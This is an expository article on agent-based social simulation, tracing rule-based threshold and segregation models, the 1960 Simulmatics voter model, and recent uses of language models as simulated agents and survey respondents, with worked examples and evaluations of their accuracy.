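# Agent-based social simulation before and after language models

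## How social simulations work, with written rules and with language models

Agent-based social simulation studies social life using computer programs in which many simulated people act and respond to one another. Researchers use it where individual choices combine in ways that are hard to foresee, as when a neighbourhood segregates or a rumour spreads. The program, called an agent-based model (ABM), computes what the agents do step by step, and the researcher observes the collective result. An agent is one simulated person (or household, firm or other actor) with its own state and its own way of choosing what to do. In a rule-based agent, every choice follows instructions or equations that the modeller wrote. Since 2022 many researchers have used a large language model (LLM) to make the choices instead, while the rest of the simulation has changed much less. An LLM is a program trained on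 very large amounts of text to continue text, and usually trained further to follow instructions.

### The parts of an agent-based model

Suppose six colleagues, Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dan, Eva and Farid, might start cycling to work. Each is an agent, and its state is whether it cycles. Under the rule of choice, an agent starts cycling once at least half of its contacts cycle, and never stops. The environment is everything else that affects what the agents can do. It is empty here, but a modeller could add rain, or a bicycle shed with room for four. The model also needs a pattern of contact. In this example the six sit in a circle, and each agent's only contacts are the two people beside it. Time moves in steps, and in each step all the agents decide at once, based on the situation at the end of the previous step.

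An agent acts once the share of its contacts who have acted reaches its threshold, a rule that the sociologist Mark Granovetter set out in 1978. In *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, Feng, Hitz and colleagues (2025) ran essentially the same rule on friendship networks from American schools, the largest with 1,877 students.

Ana starts cycling. In step 1, one of Ben's two contacts, Ana and Chloe, cycles. That is half, so he starts too. Farid, on Ana's other side, starts for the same reason. In step 2, Chloe starts because Ben cycles, although Dan does not. Eva, who sits between Dan and Farid, starts because Farid cycles. Dan now has cyclists on both sides and starts in step 3, so everyone cycles.

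If we make Chloe and Eva friends and run the simulation again, step 1 goes as before. In step 2, however, only one of Chloe's three contacts, Ben, cycles, which is less than half. Eva also has three contacts, and only Farid cycles. Dan's two contacts are Chloe and Eva, and neither cycles. Nobody changes in step 2, so nobody will change in any later step, and the habit stops at three people out of six.

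One extra friendship has halved the spread of the habit, although every colleague has the same threshold as before. This is a small case of emergence, in which agents' interactions produce a collective pattern that nobody wrote into any single agent. The textbook chapter *Simulation and social science* uses a stricter test, under which a phenomenon is emergent if describing it requires categories that are not needed to describe its parts. Its example is temperature, which a gas has and a single atom does not. Likewise, a habit can stall in a group, but a single colleague can only cycle or not cycle.

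Most ABMs also use random numbers. Holme and Liljeros, in *Mechanistic Models in Computational Social Science*, trace the practice to a 1947 program that followed neutrons in a thermonuclear explosion. In the cycling model, the program could choose the first cyclist at random. With the extra friendship, starting with Ana, Ben or Farid leads to three cyclists, starting with Chloe or Eva leads to six, and starting with Dan leads to only Dan cycling. The average over many runs is about 3.7, which no single run can produce. Modellers therefore repeat a simulation many times and look at the spread of results as well as the mean. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, ran 100 repetitions at each of twelve starting shares, for every network and every message they studied.

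### Equations, microsimulation and cellular automata

Agents are not the only way to simulate a society. In system dynamics, which Jay Forrester developed in the late 1950s, the modeller writes equations for totals and for the feedback between them. The best-known product is *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which, as Holme and Tsvetkova (2025), in *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences*, recount, projected the world's population, food supply and pollution. For the cyclists, a simple equation of this kind would be

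x(t+1) = x(t) + b · x(t) · (1 − x(t)),

where x is the share of colleagues who cycle and b sets how fast the habit catches on. This takes far less detail than six agents do. But the friendship between Chloe and Eva appears nowhere in it, and unless the modeller adjusts b by hand, the forecast is the same with the friendship and without it. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Agent Simulation to Social Simulator*, call this approach top-down and agent-based modelling bottom-up.

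Microsimulation models individuals but not the interactions between them. It starts from a large random sample of people, households or firms and ages each one a year at a time, using probabilities such as the chance that a woman of a given age has a child. Chloe, for example, might have a 5% chance of taking up cycling each year, whatever Ben did. Microsimulation results have influenced policy on state pensions and graduate taxes, particularly in Germany, Australia and Canada.

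The closest relative of the ABM is the cellular automaton, a regular grid of cells in which each cell has one of a few states and changes it by a rule that depends only on its immediate neighbours. Physicists and mathematicians devised these grids to study the properties of matter, and social scientists borrowed them to study ethnic segregation and the spread of gossip. The original circle of colleagues is a cellular automaton bent into a ring, but it stops being one when Chloe and Eva acquire a third contact, because the cells no longer all have the same number of neighbours. ABMs allow this irregularity, and their agents may also have different thresholds, move about or learn. The boundary between the two is loose, since several classic ABMs run on a grid.

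### Coleman's diagram

ABMs differ from these methods in that they aim to connect what individuals do with what happens to the group. The sociologist James Coleman drew that connection as a diagram with four corners, often called Coleman's boat. The two upper corners hold facts about a group, and the two lower corners hold facts about its members. One arrow runs down, from a social condition to the situation in which it places each person. A second runs along the bottom, from that situation to what the person does. A third runs up, from everybody's actions to a new collective outcome. The last runs across the top, from condition to outcome, and represents the kind of correlation that a statistical study can find without showing what produced it.

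A run of the cycling model repeatedly follows the three lower arrows. Who cycles now, and who knows whom, determines what Chloe sees. Her threshold then determines her choice, and the six people's choices together set the condition for the next step. The upward arrow is the hard one to work out by reasoning alone. Even a survey that measured all six thresholds perfectly would not show whether three people or six end up cycling, because that also depends on the friendships. Social scientists had already accepted this form of explanation when computers arrived, according to Holme and Tsvetkova, which helps explain why some of them took up simulation so quickly.

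### How a prompt becomes an action

An LLM performs the step shown by the arrow along the bottom. The program still tracks each agent's state, its contacts and the time. But when an agent has to choose, the program writes a piece of text, called the prompt, and sends it to the LLM instead of comparing a fraction with a threshold.

The prompt usually begins with a persona, a description of the person the LLM is to act as. Feng and colleagues took their personas from the human participants in an earlier experiment. One was a man aged 35 to 44 with a master's degree, a household income of about $75,000 to $99,000 and liberal views. The prompt then describes the situation. In their study, this was a briefing on capturing and storing carbon dioxide, followed by three possible policies, each with its cost, its starting date and the percentage of the agent's friends who endorsed it. The prompt ends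 with the permitted answers (one of the three policies, or none) and an instruction to name the choice without explaining it.

What the LLM computes is a probability for every word, or fragment of a word, that could come next. The program draws one according to those probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest. The same agent in the same situation may therefore answer differently the second time. Some researchers read off the probabilities themselves. In Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, an agent learns that k of its ten peers have accepted a claim and must answer ADOPT or DECLINE. Its chance of adopting is

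p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d)),

where a and d are the scores that the LLM gives to the first fragment of each word. Equal scores mean a chance of 50%, and a lead of two points for ADOPT means 88%.

The program then has to turn the text of the answer into a change in the simulated world. Baumann and Starnini searched each reply for YES or NO, and needed a separate procedure for replies that contained neither. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026), simulated households chose from a menu of eleven actions, and the program was meant to carry out their choices. When the researchers read through the records, they found that some households had decided to move but stayed where they were, and they had to repair the program. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (2023) introduces Concordia,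 a software library that allows more open-ended actions. Its agents describe in ordinary language what they attempt, and a component called the game master checks whether the attempt is physically plausible and describes its effects. Many LLM agents also carry memories and plans from one step to the next, which makes the prompt longer but does not change the cycle.

### The habit again, without a written threshold

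Ghaffarzadegan, Majumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, built an early and deliberately simple model of this kind. An LLM decides whether each worker in an organisation wears a blue or a green shirt, and a norm about shirt colour spreads among them. The cycling example is just as easy to convert. A modeller might tell the LLM that Chloe is a 41-year-old accountant with two children who lives five kilometres from the office, and that one of her three close colleagues now cycles to work, then ask whether she will start.

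The modeller hasn't specified a threshold in that prompt, how having children affects the decision, or what difference it makes that the habit is cycling rather than, say, smoking. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that rule-based agents exchanged abstract information and had no background knowledge of the world. An LLM associates cycling with traffic, rain and school runs, even though nobody on the project wrote those associations down.

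The modeller has also left open whether Chloe responds to the share of her contacts who cycle or to their number. In the original circle everyone has two contacts, so "at least half" and "at least one" mean the same thing. With the extra friendship the two rules give different results, and under "at least one" Chloe starts cycling in step 2 and the habit reaches everybody. A written rule has to specify one or the other. Baumann and Starnini measured what an LLM does when neither is specified. They instructed a small model, Mistral 7B, to act as a social media user trying to maximise engagement, and asked it 200 times for each combination whether it would share a political post that some of its contacts had shared. With 2 sharers among 10 contacts it agreed at most 1% of the time. With 20 among 100, the same fraction, it agreed between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. Its answers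 did not follow a fixed number either, since sharing became more likely than not at about 6 sharers among 20 contacts, but at 12 to 18 among 152.

The content of the message mattered most for agents with few contacts. When one contact in three had shared, as in Chloe's case in step 2, the LLM passed on a post in favour of gun ownership 82% of the time, and each of three other posts at most 23% of the time. In the six-person network, once Ana, Ben and Farid have shared, Chloe and Eva must decide. If they each share at these rates, the chance that at least one of them shares is 1 − 0.18², or 97%, for the gun post, and at most 1 − 0.77², or 41%, for each of the others. Under the written rule, neither would share any of the posts.

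In so bare a setting the LLM agent is closer to a rule-based one than it looks. An agent that declined was asked again whenever another of its contacts shared, and it had no memory of having declined. If f(1), f(2) and so on are its chances of sharing when it sees one sharer, two sharers and so on, then its chance of having shared by the time it has seen m of them is

1 − (1 − f(1)) · (1 − f(2)) · … · (1 − f(m)).

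An agent would behave this way if it had drawn a threshold at random at the start and kept it. Baumann and Starnini replaced the LLM with random draws from the measured probabilities and obtained nearly the same cascades. In this case, the LLM therefore contributed only a table of probabilities that a modeller would otherwise have had to assume or collect from people. Replacing the LLM this way is presumably harder when prompts include more personas, memories and conversation, because each addition adds a dimension to the table.

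Personas alone can greatly change how many peers must accept a claim before an agent does. Banerjee and Moghaddas tested this with claims about the next day's temperature in Boston and an even smaller LLM. Agents with a credulous persona accepted a claim after a single peer had, while those with a hardened, sceptical persona never did. The number also depended on how the peers were described. Agents accepted a plausible claim when three peers described as experts backed it, but needed more than nine if the peers were described as unreliable.

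Whether the threshold that an LLM supplies resembles a human one is a separate matter, and Feng and colleagues could test it because they had people's answers to the same kind of choices. They defined the threshold as

(value of the status quo − value of the new option) / weight given to friends' choices,

and estimated each term from the answers. All five LLMs they tried had lower average thresholds than the people whose profiles they had been given. In the carbon policy experiment, friends' endorsement accounted for 13% of the importance of all the attributes for human participants and 51% for GPT-3.5. A newer model, GPT-5 mini, came in at 12%, slightly below the humans, yet its average threshold was still lower than theirs. These differences grow once agents influence one another. When agents based on GPT-3.5 made up a fifth of a simulated network, 2.2 times as many members switched to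 a new messaging app as in a network with human thresholds only. A modeller who leaves the threshold out of the prompt still gets one, and on this evidence it makes habits spread too easily.

With a language model, the modeller also makes some decisions through the wording of the prompt instead of through rules. Liu and colleagues tested two instructions on households in a simulated residential block, and neither instruction mentioned moving house. When told to pick as many or as few actions as the situation called for, households chatted and went about their routines, and some decided to move in only one of six runs. When told to pick one action, at least some households decided to move in every one of the six runs.

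Social scientists began to simulate soon after universities acquired computers, and by the early 1960s they had built models of voters for John F. Kennedy's presidential campaign and for local referendums. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, begin the history of agent-based models proper with Thomas Schelling's checkerboard models of segregation, published around 1971. *Simulation and social science*, however, finds the referendum model, in which fifty simulated individuals exchanged information, already very similar to a modern agent-based model. The field stayed small through the 1980s, then grew quickly in the 1990s and early 2000s, gaining its own journal and a European association. Its growth stalled from 2010, as research on large digital datasets overtook it. The turn to LLMs began in 2022 with *Social Simulacra*,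 in which Joon Sung Park and colleagues filled mock online communities with LLM-generated users. ChatGPT was released that November, and a simulated town whose residents were all LLM agents followed in 2023.

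## Simulated voters, from the 1960 US election to language-model survey respondents

Kennedy's simulated voters came from the Simulmatics Corporation, which Edward Greenfield, an advertising man and political consultant, opened in New York in February 1959. Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the research, and the psychologist Robert Abelson built the election model with him. They wanted a program that could predict how each part of the electorate would respond to something a candidate had not yet done. In 1960 the pressing issue was religion. No Catholic had ever been president, and Kennedy's advisers had to decide how openly he should talk about his Catholicism.

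### Voters as entries in a table

The program used data from old opinion polls, which Janda's *Computer applications in political science* (1967) counts as some fifty national surveys from 1952 to 1958. Pool's team sorted the respondents into 480 types by seven variables. One type might be lower-income Protestant women in the rural Midwest who called themselves Democrats. The team also grouped the issues into 52 clusters, according to an extract from the historian Jill Lepore's account in History News Network's *How the Simulmatics Corporation Invented the Future*. This produced a table of 24,960 cells, each recording how many people of one type had taken each side of one issue.

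A table this large needs many interviews. One poll of 1,500 people puts about three in each type, far too few for a reliable estimate. Simmons and Hare (2023), in *Large Language Models as Subpopulation Representative Models*, call this the sparse cell problem, and pollsters still face it. Fifty polls of that size would supply about 156 people per type on average. However, pooling polls meant relying on old answers, which by the 1960 election ranged from about two to about eight years old.

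### One voter type through the calculation

Each type needed a rule to convert its old answers into a vote in an election nobody had yet polled. For Protestant Republicans, party and religion both favoured Richard Nixon, so the rule started from how the type had leaned in 1956. *Election Simulation* (1965) notes that 1956 was the year of Eisenhower's landslide, so the rule had some bias towards Nixon built in.

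Protestant Democrats were harder, because their party favoured Kennedy and their religion might not. Earlier studies of American voters had called this cross-pressure and had found that people under it often stayed at home. In simplified form, the rule for these types was

Kennedy = (D − A) · (1 − 2N)
Nixon = (R + A) · (1 − 2N),

where D and R are the shares of the type who leaned Democratic and Republican in 1958, A is the share expected to desert Kennedy because he was a Catholic, and N is the type's usual rate of not voting. Doubling N represents the extra abstention.

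Suppose D is 70%, R is 30%, A is 15% and N is 20% among the rural Midwestern women (the figures are invented). Kennedy then gets 55% × 0.6, or 33% of the type, Nixon gets 45% × 0.6, or 27%, and the remaining 40% stay at home. Without the religious issue, Kennedy would have had 70% × 0.8, or 56%, and Nixon 30% × 0.8, or 24%. The issue cuts Kennedy's lead in this type from 32 points to 6, and much of the loss comes from women who don't vote.

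Catholic Republicans faced the opposite pressure, and the rule moved some of them to Kennedy. The program then combined the voter types in proportion to their numbers in each state. States with many Catholics therefore moved towards Kennedy and states with many Protestant Democrats moved away from him, although no rule was specific to any state.

Comparing these losses and gains, the team reasoned that Kennedy had already lost most of the Protestant votes he would lose over his religion, while an open fight over bigotry could still win him votes from Catholics and others who resented it. The team therefore saw no sense in trying to "brush the religious issue under the rug", a phrase quoted in The Saturday Evening Post's *The People Machine* (2018).

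### How close the forecast came

Janda reports that the simulated results correlated .82 with Kennedy's actual vote across 32 Northern states. Pool wrote in 1965 that weighting each state by its electoral votes made little difference to the fit. The correlation is a good result for a program whose newest data came from 1958, and Janda counted it among the earliest successes in simulating social life.

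A correlation of .82 means that Kennedy tended to do better in the states where the program had forecast he would do well. Holme and Liljeros describe it as "82% accuracy", but it does not mean that the program was right 82% of the time. If a program forecast 40%, 45% and 50% in three states and the candidate won 50%, 55% and 60%, the correlation would be a perfect 1 even though every forecast was ten points too low. The correlation also does not show how much the religious rule contributed, because differences in party loyalty between states are fairly stable from one election to the next, and the polls had already captured them.

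Pool's team ran essentially the same model again for the 1964 contest between Lyndon Johnson and Barry Goldwater. Janda thought this showed the real value of simulation, because adjusting the equations forced the researchers to spell out vague ideas about why people vote as they do.

The program treated each voter as a demographic type who would answer as such people had answered before, apart from a correction for the new issue. Voters did not talk to one another or affect one another's choices. This makes Simulmatics closer to microsimulation than to the referendum model of interacting voters that Abelson later built.

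A 1966 simulation of the US House of Representatives by Michael Shapiro and Cleo Cherryholmes included interaction between voters, which Pool's voter table could not represent. It first scored each member's likely view of a bill from his background. Members with strong predispositions voted accordingly. The undecided "talked" to other members drawn at random, with better odds for colleagues from the same party, region or committee. The simulation predicted 85% of individual votes correctly, and its estimates of the split on some fifty bills correlated above .95 with the real ones. These results can't be compared directly with Pool's, because party and past record predict a congressman's vote far better than a Midwestern farmer's.

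### What Simulmatics changed

Soon after the election, Harper's Magazine ran a story crediting a secret "People Machine" with a part in Kennedy's victory. The political scientist Harold Lasswell had called it "the A-bomb of the social sciences". The campaign's press secretary denied having used it. According to GPB's review (2020) of Lepore's *If Then*, the company had produced three reports for the campaign, but much of what they recommended was already common wisdom among Kennedy's advisers. Kennedy did confront anti-Catholic prejudice and take a firm line on civil rights, as the reports advised, but this is weak evidence that they influenced him.

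The Harper's story is also a problematic source. Mnookin recounts in *Before Google and Facebook* (2020) that its writer, Thomas Morgan, had edited the reports he described and within months held a stake in the company.

Lepore, in *IF THEN* (2020), nonetheless treats the company as an ancestor of Facebook, Google and Cambridge Analytica, the British firm that harvested Facebook users' data for political targeting. Mnookin objects that Simulmatics failed at almost everything it tried. It helped The New York Times report the 1962 midterm elections, and the newspaper called the work "a completely disorganised shambles". It later studied counterinsurgency in Vietnam and tried to predict riots in American cities. The Pentagon's research agency, which supplied about 70% of Simulmatics' revenue, concluded that the company discredited behavioural research in general. Simulmatics went bankrupt in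 1970.

Lepore acknowledges these failures. She concludes that data were scarce, models weak and computers slow, and mainly claims that the ambition survived. But others could have developed the same ambition without inheriting it from Simulmatics. In *SimPolitics*, McKelvey (2026) describes a 1972 book on computers in political campaigns that mentioned Simulmatics in a footnote and focused on databases and direct mail. Campaigns of the time evidently found address lists more useful than simulated voters. On balance, the critics seem right that the company had little direct influence.

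### Silicon samples

The sparse cell problem persisted after Simulmatics. Simmons and Hare note that response rates to telephone surveys now routinely fall below 10%, which makes small groups even harder to measure. The standard remedy is multilevel regression and poststratification, which estimates opinion in a thinly covered group partly from similar groups, then weights the groups by their size in the population. The method still requires survey data on the question being studied.

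A language model offers another way to fill the empty cells, since its training text includes opinions from many kinds of people. A silicon sample is a set of survey answers that an LLM produces when a researcher gives it the personas of many respondents, one at a time. Lisa Argyle, Ethan Busby and colleagues coined the term and set out the method in *Out of One, Many* (2023), using GPT-3, a model from 2020.

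The researchers turned the records of real respondents to the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of voters, into short first-person descriptions, with facts such as race, age, gender, party, ideology, interest in politics and church attendance. Each description stopped just before the name of the candidate the person had voted for, and the researchers recorded the probabilities that GPT-3 gave to the possible names.

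In the 2012 survey, 40.4% of voters had chosen the Republican, Mitt Romney, and GPT-3's estimate was 39.1%. For Donald Trump, the survey found 47.7% in 2016, compared with GPT-3's 43.2%, and 41.2% in 2020, compared with 47.2%. GPT-3 therefore underestimated the Republican share by 1.3 points in 2012 and 4.5 points in 2016, and overestimated it by 6 points in 2020. Agreement was much stronger at the level of individual voters, where correlations designed for yes-or-no variables were .90 or higher in all three years. GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it did not include the result of the 2020 election.

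A good part of that agreement comes from the persona. Anyone told that a voter is a conservative and a strong Republican can guess the vote, and GPT-3 did much worse with independents who leaned to neither party. Pool's team had a similar advantage, since their voter types also included party. Argyle and colleagues therefore also gave the model a respondent's other answers as an interview and asked it for the missing one. They found that pairs of answers were similarly related in the real and simulated data.

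Later work did not need to base each persona on a real respondent's record. *Random Silicon Sampling* (2024) drew personas at random from the demographic make-up of a group. The simulated split between Joe Biden and Trump in 2020 was very close to that of the ANES respondents, with an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.0004 (zero means two distributions are identical). In a roughly even two-way race, that corresponds to a gap of about 1.4 percentage points. On other questions, the fit was good for some groups and poor for others.

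### The right average with the wrong spread

These vote shares are all averages, and an average can be right even when the individual simulated answers are wrong. Suppose a survey asks 100 members of a group to rate the police from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm), and an LLM then answers for the same 100 people.

| | Real group | Simulated group |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 50 people give 30, 50 give 90 | 50 agents give 55, 50 give 65 |
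| Average | 60 | 60 |
| Standard deviation | 30 | 5 |
| Share rating the police below 50 | 50% | 0% |

A newspaper that printed only the average would not notice the difference between the real and simulated data. But a researcher who used the simulated data to estimate how many people distrust the police would conclude that nobody does, when in fact half do. The smaller spread in the simulated data also distorts statistical tests. If a second group of 100 has the same spread as the first and an average two points higher, the standard error of the difference is about 4.2 points in the real data, so the gap is indistinguishable from chance. In the simulated data the standard error is 0.7 points, so the same gap appears statistically significant.

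Simulated people tend to differ from one another less than real people do, a problem called variance compression. James Bisbee, Joshua Clinton and colleagues documented it in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024). They gave ChatGPT the personas of ANES respondents from 2016 and 2020 and asked how warmly each felt towards eleven social and political groups. The average answers were close to the survey's, but they varied less. The researchers also used regression to estimate how traits such as age or party relate to these feelings, and 48% of the coefficients from the simulated data differed significantly from those from the real data. About a third of these had the wrong sign, meaning that a trait associated with warmer feelings in real people was associated with colder feelings in the simulation, or the reverse.

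Bisbee and colleagues also found that small changes in the wording of the prompt altered the distribution of answers, and that the same prompt gave significantly different answers three months later. Pool's table would have given the same answer in 1964 as in 1960, but a company can change a commercial model without notice, so the second finding is a serious problem for anyone who uses one.

The table also had the advantage of recording how votes split within each group. Suppose 70 of 100 rural voters and 30 of 100 urban voters choose the Republican. The table stores 70% and 30%. An LLM that always names the likeliest candidate produces 100 rural Republican votes and no urban ones. The overall result is 50% either way, but the simulated country has no rural Democrats. Researchers can avoid this by using the model's probabilities instead of its single answers, as Argyle and colleagues did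 and as *LLM Generated Distribution-Based Prediction of US Electoral Results, Part I* (2024) proposes. This works only if the probabilities are accurate.

The level of support for each issue within a voter type also does not show how one person's answers are related. If half of a type supports a tax cut and half supports a new hospital, the same people may support both, or each person may support only one. Pool's table recorded each issue separately, so it could not distinguish these cases. An LLM can, at least in principle, when the prompt includes the person's earlier answers. This is the only respect in which the interview test of Argyle and colleagues clearly goes beyond anything Simulmatics could attempt.

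### Whose opinions the model supplies

When a persona leaves something unspecified, the LLM fills it in from its training, with a bias in particular directions. Shibani Santurkar, Esin Durmus and colleagues measured this bias in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). They compared the answers of nine language models with those of 60 US demographic groups on 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys.

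When given no persona, the models expressed opinions about as far from those of the American public as Democrats' and Republicans' views on climate change are from each other. Models further trained on human feedback leaned towards the views of liberal, educated and well-off people. One of them put approval of Biden above 99%, far higher than in any large group of Americans. Older people and the widowed were among the groups the models represented worst. Telling a model to answer as a member of a given group usually brought its answers closer to that group's, but a gap remained, and the groups that had been poorly represented mostly still were.

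Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson give two reasons why language models may misrepresent demographic groups in a 2025 article in Nature Machine Intelligence. Text that names a person's identity is often written by outsiders to the group, so a model told to speak as a blind person may reproduce what sighted people imagine. Training also rewards the most likely continuation, which favours a group's typical answer over its range of answers. Their studies, with 3,200 human participants and four LLMs, found both effects. If they are right, adding more demographic labels will not fix variance compression, because the labels themselves elicit the stereotype.

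### Tests since 2025

One response has been to train models directly on survey results, as Joseph Suh, Serina Chang and colleagues did in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions of Public Opinions* (2025). Their model learned to predict the whole distribution of a group's answers, which reduced the gap between its predictions and the survey results by up to 46% compared with earlier methods. The improvement extended to surveys and groups outside the training data. Training on surveys also makes the method more like Pool's, because its accuracy again comes from a large store of old polls.

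Building a silicon sample involves many small decisions, including the choice of model, the temperature, the facts in the persona and the form of the question. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) repeats the interview test of Argyle and colleagues on 500 ANES respondents from 2016, simulating the same people under every combination of settings. Fidelity varied a great deal, and settings that reproduced one feature of the human data well often did badly on another. A researcher who tries several versions and reports the best can therefore make the method look far more reliable than it is. Silicon samples would be most useful where there are no human data to compare them with, but in that situation a researcher cannot know which version is best.

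None of these results comes from the models released in 2026, so the size of the errors today is uncertain. But researchers have found compressed variance in several generations of models. For now, the evidence supports using silicon samples to try out a questionnaire or roughly estimate an average, but gives little support for using them to study small groups, disagreement within a group, or the relations between opinions.

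Elections remain the most public test, because the result becomes known on a fixed date. *A Large-Scale Simulation on Large Language Models for Decision-Making in Political Science* (2024) returns to state-by-state simulation and compares the output of three versions of a procedure with the 2020 and 2024 results in 22 states, half of them closely fought. The 2020 comparison is an easier test than it looks, because a recent model's training data includes extensive text about that election.

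Aaru, a New York start-up that polls LLM agents instead of people, forecast the 2024 US presidential election before the vote. It gives each agent a demographic profile and news similar to what a person with that profile would read. Semafor reported that year that the company's simulations pointed to a narrow victory for Kamala Harris, but Donald Trump won. Most conventional polls had also shown a very close race, so the miss does not prove that the agents are worse than people at answering pollsters. However, it gave no sign that the simulations had captured anything the pollsters had missed.

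## Residential segregation from mild preferences

In the late 1960s, the economist Thomas Schelling built a model of residential segregation in which households affect one another, unlike the voters Simulmatics simulated in 1960. A household that moves changes both the neighbourhood it leaves and the one it joins, and other households may then want to move too. The two groups in the model can end up living largely apart even though every household would accept an evenly mixed neighbourhood. Introductory courses on agent-based modelling now usually include the model, but researchers still disagree about how much it explains.

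### Sakoda's checkerboard

The idea of studying society by moving counters around a board predates Schelling. Hegselmann (2017), in *Thomas C. Schelling and James M. Sakoda*, traces it to James Minoru Sakoda, a psychology student born in California to Japanese parents. In 1942 the US government began removing everyone of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast, about 113,000 people, and holding them in guarded camps. Two thirds of them, including Sakoda, were American citizens. A research project at Berkeley hired Sakoda to observe life in the camps while he was imprisoned in them. He wrote about 1,800 pages of reports and hid his role from most of the other inmates, who feared informers.

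Sakoda's doctoral thesis of 1949 analysed relations between administrators and inmates at the Minidoka camp in Idaho. A five-page appendix describes a game with six red and six black checkers on a six-by-six board. The checkers took turns moving one square, towards their own colour in one round and away from the other colour in the next. They ended up in separate clusters with a gap between them, which Sakoda compared to factions, ghettos and delinquent gangs.

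He published a computer version in 1971. Each agent now had an attitude towards its own group and another towards the other group, usually +1 (liking), 0 (indifference) or −1 (dislike). It scored each square it could move to by adding up, over all the other agents on the board,

attitude / √distance,

and moved to the square with the highest total. A liked agent one square away added 1 to the score, and a disliked agent four squares away subtracted a half. Agents who disliked the other group but were indifferent to their own formed much the same clusters as agents who also liked their own. In this model, at least, dislike of outsiders was enough to separate the groups.

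### Why Schelling's version became the famous one

Schelling began working on his segregation model with pencil and paper on a flight, because he had nothing to read. At home he continued with his son's coin collection, and a colleague, Herbert Scarf, suggested putting the coins on a checkerboard with some squares left empty. Schelling described the result in a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, *Models of Segregation* (1969), and then in a journal article, *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971). The article appeared in the second issue of the Journal of Mathematical Sociology, one issue after Sakoda's.

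Hegselmann shows that if Sakoda's agents valued their own group at +1 and the other at −1, looked only at the eight squares around them, and accepted the nearest square with a total of at least zero, they would behave exactly like Schelling's agents when the latter refuse to be in a local minority. Sakoda's original agents looked at the whole board and always sought the best square within reach, so Schelling's model is a special case of Sakoda's only after these rules are changed.

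Google Scholar lists two citations of Sakoda's article in its first ten years, while Schelling's became the most cited in the journal's history. This is partly because Schelling's model was easier to try. Sakoda's calculations required a computer, which few social scientists could use, and computers of the time usually printed results on paper, so users generally could not watch the agents move. Schelling's readers needed only coins, and in 1974 he urged them to try the model, which he said took about five minutes.

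Schelling was also already a well-known strategist and government adviser, and racial segregation was a pressing political issue. Hegselmann sees this as an example of what the sociologist Robert Merton called the Matthew effect, in which eminent scientists receive more credit than unknown ones for comparable work. Schelling kept returning to his model, including in a popular book of 1978, whereas Sakoda worked mainly on statistical software and listed only one talk about his own model. Sakoda died in June 2005, remembered mostly for his origami. Four months later, the Nobel committee awarded Schelling the prize in economics and cited the segregation models among his achievements.

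### The rules and one agent's decision

The standard version of Schelling's model works as follows.

1. Scatter two groups, usually of equal size, at random over a board of 13 by 16 squares. Put at most one agent on each square and leave 25 to 30% of the squares empty.
2. Choose a threshold, the smallest share of like neighbours that an agent will accept.
3. Look at the eight squares around an agent and compute its share, which is like neighbours / (like neighbours + unlike neighbours). Empty squares do not count.
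4. If the share is at or above the threshold, the agent stays. If it is below, the agent moves to the nearest empty square where its share would reach the threshold.
5. Go on to the next agent, and continue until every agent is content or those who are not have nowhere acceptable to go.

Schelling moved the coins by hand in no strict order. He reported that the order changed the particular outcome a good deal but its general character very little. He did not specify what an agent does if two acceptable squares are equally near or if there is none. Hegselmann fills these gaps by having the agent choose at random between equally near squares and stay put if no square is acceptable.

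An agent with three like neighbours, four unlike neighbours and one empty square beside it has a share of like neighbours of 3/7, or about 0.43. It stays if the threshold is 0.4 and moves if the threshold is 0.5.

When an agent moves, it also changes other agents' shares of like neighbours. Suppose a neighbour from its own group had four like and four unlike neighbours, and was just content at 0.5. It now has three like and four unlike, so its share falls to 0.43 and it becomes discontented. Where the agent arrives, a member of the other group with three like and three unlike neighbours gains a fourth unlike one, and its share also falls from 0.5 to 0.43. When these two agents move, they may make others discontented in the same way.

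### How much segregation, and under which rules

When two equal groups are mixed randomly on a board, an average of 50% of an agent's neighbours are of its own kind. American Scientist (2013) reports that this average rises to about 80% if agents insist only on not being in the minority. Schelling found that slight segregation begins when agents demand that just one third of their neighbours be like them. At that threshold, few agents are discontented in the initial random mix. For example, only about 23% of agents with seven neighbours have two or fewer of their own kind.

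Schelling also varied the groups' relative sizes and how demanding they were. Segregation was much stronger when one group greatly outnumbered the other than when the groups were equal in size. A more demanding group ended up with only a slightly higher share of like neighbours than the other, because any boundary between two groups separates both. Agents who set both a lower and an upper limit on like neighbours produced more complicated patterns, and many of them could not find a place that satisfied them.

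Later researchers changed the rules in many small ways, often without checking whether the changes mattered. In *The Varieties of Schelling Model Experience*, Boke, Sorochkin and colleagues (2026) ran 54 versions of the model. They combined three ways of searching for a square (nearest first, nearer squares more often, or at random) with three conditions for moving there (always, only if it is better, or only if it meets the threshold). They also varied how many squares an agent may inspect and whether agents can share a square. For each version, they tried many thresholds and population densities on a board of about 10,000 squares, with neighbourhoods reaching ten squares in every direction.

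The results fall into three classes, according to what happens as the threshold rises.

| Behaviour as the threshold rises | Versions |
|---|---|
| Mixed at first, then segregated | 14 |
| Mixed, then segregated, then mixed again | 20 |
| Mixed throughout | 10 |
| Either of the last two, depending on how far agents search | 10 |

Segregation typically began at a threshold between 0.35 and 0.5. With Schelling's moving rule and his small neighbourhood of eight squares, it began at about 0.3. The model's best-known result therefore holds up, but only 14 of the 54 versions behaved as most people would expect across the whole range of thresholds, with segregation appearing as demands rise and persisting as they rise further.

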